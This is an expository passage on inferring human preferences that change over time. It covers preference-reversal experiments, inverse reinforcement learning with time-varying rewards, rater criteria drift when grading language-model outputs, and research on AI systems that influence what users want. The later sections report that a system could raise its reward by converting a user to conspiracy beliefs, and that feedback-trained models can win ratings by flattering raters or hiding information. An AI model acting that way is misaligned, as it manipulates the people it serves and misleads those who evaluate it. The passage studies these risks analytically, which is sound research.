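Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, suggest another explanation, which they call shaping. People who are unsure what something is worth to them may move towards the prices they have seen. Suppose five people ask 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 for a bet, and the lowest asker sells at the second-lowest ask, 5. That price is below the middle ask of 6, so if everyone drifts towards it, most asks fall. They probably fall furthest for the riskier bet, because people are less sure what it is worth. Reversals then become rarer even though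 nobody has discovered a preference. In Cox and Grether's own data, people's asks followed earlier prices.

Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets that controlled for shaping. The gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up decreased with experience, but preference reversals did not. Sugden also reports earlier tests in which people often still violated the standard theory of rational choice after repeated, paid experience.

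This is fairly strong evidence against Plott's hypothesis as a general rule, but weaker evidence about films or food, because a selling price for a gamble is an unusual thing to have a preference about, and eating something gives more direct feedback than an auction does. Each view could be right about some choices. Where people do construct their preferences, an observer has no single reward function to recover. A film service might find that star ratings and viewing choices rank the same films differently, without either being a distortion of the viewer's real ranking. Simon and colleagues (2008) suggest that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand and don't have to keep to them in later decisions.

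### Letting the inferred reward vary

An observer can allow for changing values by inferring a different reward for each period. But without a limit on how the reward changes, any viewing history would fit the greedy explanation that the viewer always plays what they like most that evening. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that rewards that vary over time are even more ambiguous than fixed ones, and reduces the ambiguity by assuming, for example, that the reward switches as few times as possible.

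The flexible version of the inverse contextual bandit method from Hüyük and colleagues assumes gradual change instead. Its prior is that a decision-maker's beliefs follow a random walk, with each step drawn from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. Suppose the weight a viewer puts on suspense rises by 2 over ten evenings, and the steps have a standard deviation of 0.5. Under the random walk, ten steps of 0.2 are about 1,300 times as probable as a single jump of 2, because the probability depends on the sum of the squared steps, which is 0.4 for the small steps and 4 for the jump. An observer that assumed few switches would favour the jump. When data are sparse, the shape of an inferred change may therefore come mostly from the observer's assumptions.

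Sharing information between neighbouring periods makes the inferences more accurate. Hüyük and colleagues also tried splitting the record into five periods and inferring a separate fixed reward for each. Across their seven simulated decision-makers, the average error in the inferred beliefs was between 0.29 and 0.37 with this approach, compared with 0.13 to 0.20 for the flexible method. Splitting the record was even less accurate than assuming one fixed reward throughout, because each period had too little data.

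The values inferred from the transplant records were plotted as a line for each patient feature, showing its share of the total weight in each year. INR, one of the two blood measures whose importance rose, fell and recovered following changes in transplant policy, was the least important of the eight features in 2000. Bilirubin, a third measure in the same severity score, gained importance only from 2008, six years after the score came into use. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that the score gives bilirubin less weight, so it may have begun to matter only when patients were generally sicker. A feature's share can rise just because other weights fall, but the weights on INR and creatinine did increase.

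These lines could describe doctors like Nina, who were learning what helps patients survive, or doctors like Omar, who had come to care more about treating the sickest first. The flexible method fits both cases equally well because it doesn't assume a reason for the change.

Ashwood and others (2022) developed dynamic inverse reinforcement learning and applied it to mice. As *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes the method, it combines a few fixed "goal maps", which give a value to every place, using weights that change smoothly over time:

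Rₜ(place) = w₁(t) × map₁(place) + w₂(t) × map₂(place) + …

The inferred values are therefore a few maps of the space, each with a weight that shows how much that map mattered to the mouse at each moment. Suppose one map has a high value at a water spout and another has a high value at the exit. As a thirsty mouse drinks, the weight on the first map might fall and the weight on the second might rise, even though the mouse has not learned anything or acquired a new taste. An observer who included thirst in the state could describe the mouse's behaviour with a fixed reward.

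*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning* replaces the smooth weights with a small set of rewards that the animal switches between. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also infers changing rewards from the behaviour of mice, including some in a maze. Researchers can check whether such rewards predict behaviour and look plausible, but they have no independent record of what a mouse valued.

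### People who grade AI outputs

Developers of language models rely on judgements of the models' outputs from people who may still be working out what they want. Shankar and colleagues observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). Nine people who had built software with language models used EvalGen, a tool that helps users write automatic checks for a model's outputs. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Participants marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selected the checks that agreed best with their marks.

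Participants changed their standards as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to accept those that were mostly proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and wasn't sure whether that was acceptable, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

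Pooling all of a person's grades can produce a standard they never held. Suppose a rater grades twenty outputs in which two of the three items are proper nouns, rejecting the first ten under the strict rule and accepting the last ten under the lenient one. A model fitted to all twenty grades would estimate that this rater accepts such outputs half the time.

Whether to trust the earlier or the later grades depends on why the standard changed. A rater who adds a criterion after seeing a new fault has probably discovered something they cared about all along, so their later grades are better evidence. A rater who relaxes a criterion may have realised that it never mattered much, or may have got used to what the model can manage. If they have got used to the model, their earlier grades may better reflect what they would want from a better one. A developer could test which explanation is right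 by showing the rater outputs from a better model and seeing whether they go back to the stricter criterion.

Consistent grading doesn't show that a rater's standards have settled. One participant twice marked an output as bad to match earlier grades, not because they thought it was bad. Letting raters learn before recording their judgements may be more useful. The two participants who graded some outputs before choosing criteria found this very useful. A participant who had started by choosing criteria suggested making everyone look at 20 or more examples beforehand.

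Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle people's criteria, because the criteria depended on the outputs and a new model could set off the drift again. They compare the drift to the way teachers revise a marking scheme as they see more students' work. Their study is good evidence that drift happens, but it can't show how long drift lasts, because it covered only nine people working on one task for at most 40 minutes.

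### When the system changes the person

A system that acts on what it has inferred can also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving the person a cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate outcomes, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change both θ and the situation, s. Each step therefore has several possible rewards, R_θ(s, a, s′), depending on which cognitive state the person evaluates it from.

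In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now rates being shown them at −100, but as a believer he would rate it at +100. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings at each moment, it loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so by the third step converting him gives a higher total. Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this for simple cases with two cognitive states and a change that can't be undone. In these cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if the person's average rating after it can be higher than the best average without it.

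Planning only one step ahead isn't a reliable solution. A system that does so may choose clickbait, which raises a user's engagement today but makes them trust its later recommendations less.

Evaluating everything by Bob's initial preferences can lock him into them, even though it seems safer. If he was a believer at the start, the system would keep him one, and would convert him back if he later changed his mind. The same approach can also push people away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A system serving his initial ambition would encourage him to become one, and would keep him in that life after he came to hate it.

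Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences someone if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. Because θ includes beliefs, this definition covers helping Nina discover thrillers, getting Omar used to them, and converting Bob. It also covers the robot that explores on a person's behalf. Most people would object to only some of these, but the mathematics doesn't distinguish between them. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable when the same numbers are used to describe a different story.

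### Which preferences to serve

Suppose a service must play Omar either ten thrillers or ten comedies. The better choice depends on which version of Omar evaluates the films:

| Evaluation by | Ten thrillers | Ten comedies |
|---|---|---|
| Omar's initial taste | 0 | 20 |
| Omar's taste on each evening | 22.1 | 20 |
| Omar's taste at the end | 35.7 | 20 |

The best choice also depends on the length of the plan. If each evening is judged by Omar's taste at the time, eight evenings of thrillers would be worth a total of 15.4 and eight evenings of comedies 16, so the service should play comedies.

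Nina's initial estimates give the same totals as Omar's initial taste, 0 and 20. But ten thrillers would actually be worth 40 to her, so a service that treated her initial estimates as her preferences would stop her from finding out what she likes. Once she knows her taste, her later, informed and endorsed preferences would all favour thrillers. Choosing a target is therefore much harder when people's tastes change than when people discover them.

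Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets. The table covers the main ones and adds endorsed preferences, which are those a person regards as most truly their own.

| Target | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | The person set these terms before the system could influence them | Can lock in early mistakes, or lead someone like Derek into a life he will hate |
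| Preferences at each moment | The person living through each moment judges it | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
| Later preferences | People often refine their views with experience | Rewards any influence that improves the final verdict |
| Preferences as they would develop without the system | Leaves room for people to change naturally | Gives up on helping people improve on that natural course |
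| Informed preferences | Allows for ignorance and bias | Someone has to decide what counts as a correction |
| Endorsed preferences | Lets people decide which of their own choices to trust | They may have no answer, or a different answer tomorrow |
| Every version of the person at once | Makes no version worse off than without the system | May allow the system to do nothing at all |

Carroll and colleagues compare the usual training of language models on human feedback to serving the preferences people have later, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can then earn a better rating by flattering the rater or hiding information. This may help explain why language models tend to tell users what they want to hear.

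An observer trying to serve informed preferences can't distinguish mistakes from values by behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. The observer also has to decide which experiences count as information. Omar would prefer thrillers if he had watched ten of them, but that doesn't show that he is mistaken now.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman defended a form of endorsed preferences in emails to Sugden in 2015. He argued that people often feel that some choices, such as those they make when calm or with time to reflect, express their "true self" better than others. In one of his examples, people imagined losing a theatre ticket and, separately, losing the ticket's price in cash, and said in each case whether they would buy a ticket. Some who first considered the lost ticket said they wouldn't buy another, then changed their answer after considering the lost cash. Those who considered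 the cash first said they would buy one, and kept that answer when they considered the lost ticket. Kahneman took this to mean that people put more trust in the answer prompted by the lost cash, although he called the study informal.

Kahneman accepted that this doesn't always work. When people saw that they had given conflicting answers about saving lives, depending on whether the question was worded in terms of lives saved or lives lost, they were often at a loss. Sugden doubted that people think in terms of a true self as often as Kahneman supposed. He also suspected that which self they consider the true one depends on the context in which they are asked. Omar's calm self might endorse comedies this month and thrillers the next.

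A system could avoid choosing between versions of a person by acting only when every version would be at least as well off as if the system had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues propose this rule but acknowledge that it is often too cautious. If Omar would otherwise keep watching comedies, the rule excludes the ten thrillers because he initially prefers comedies, even though he would be glad of the thrillers by the end.

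Carroll and colleagues' examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each target can fail but not how often it would. The system in these examples also already knows every version of the person's preferences and how its actions would change them. A real system would have to infer all of this from behaviour, so its task would be harder.
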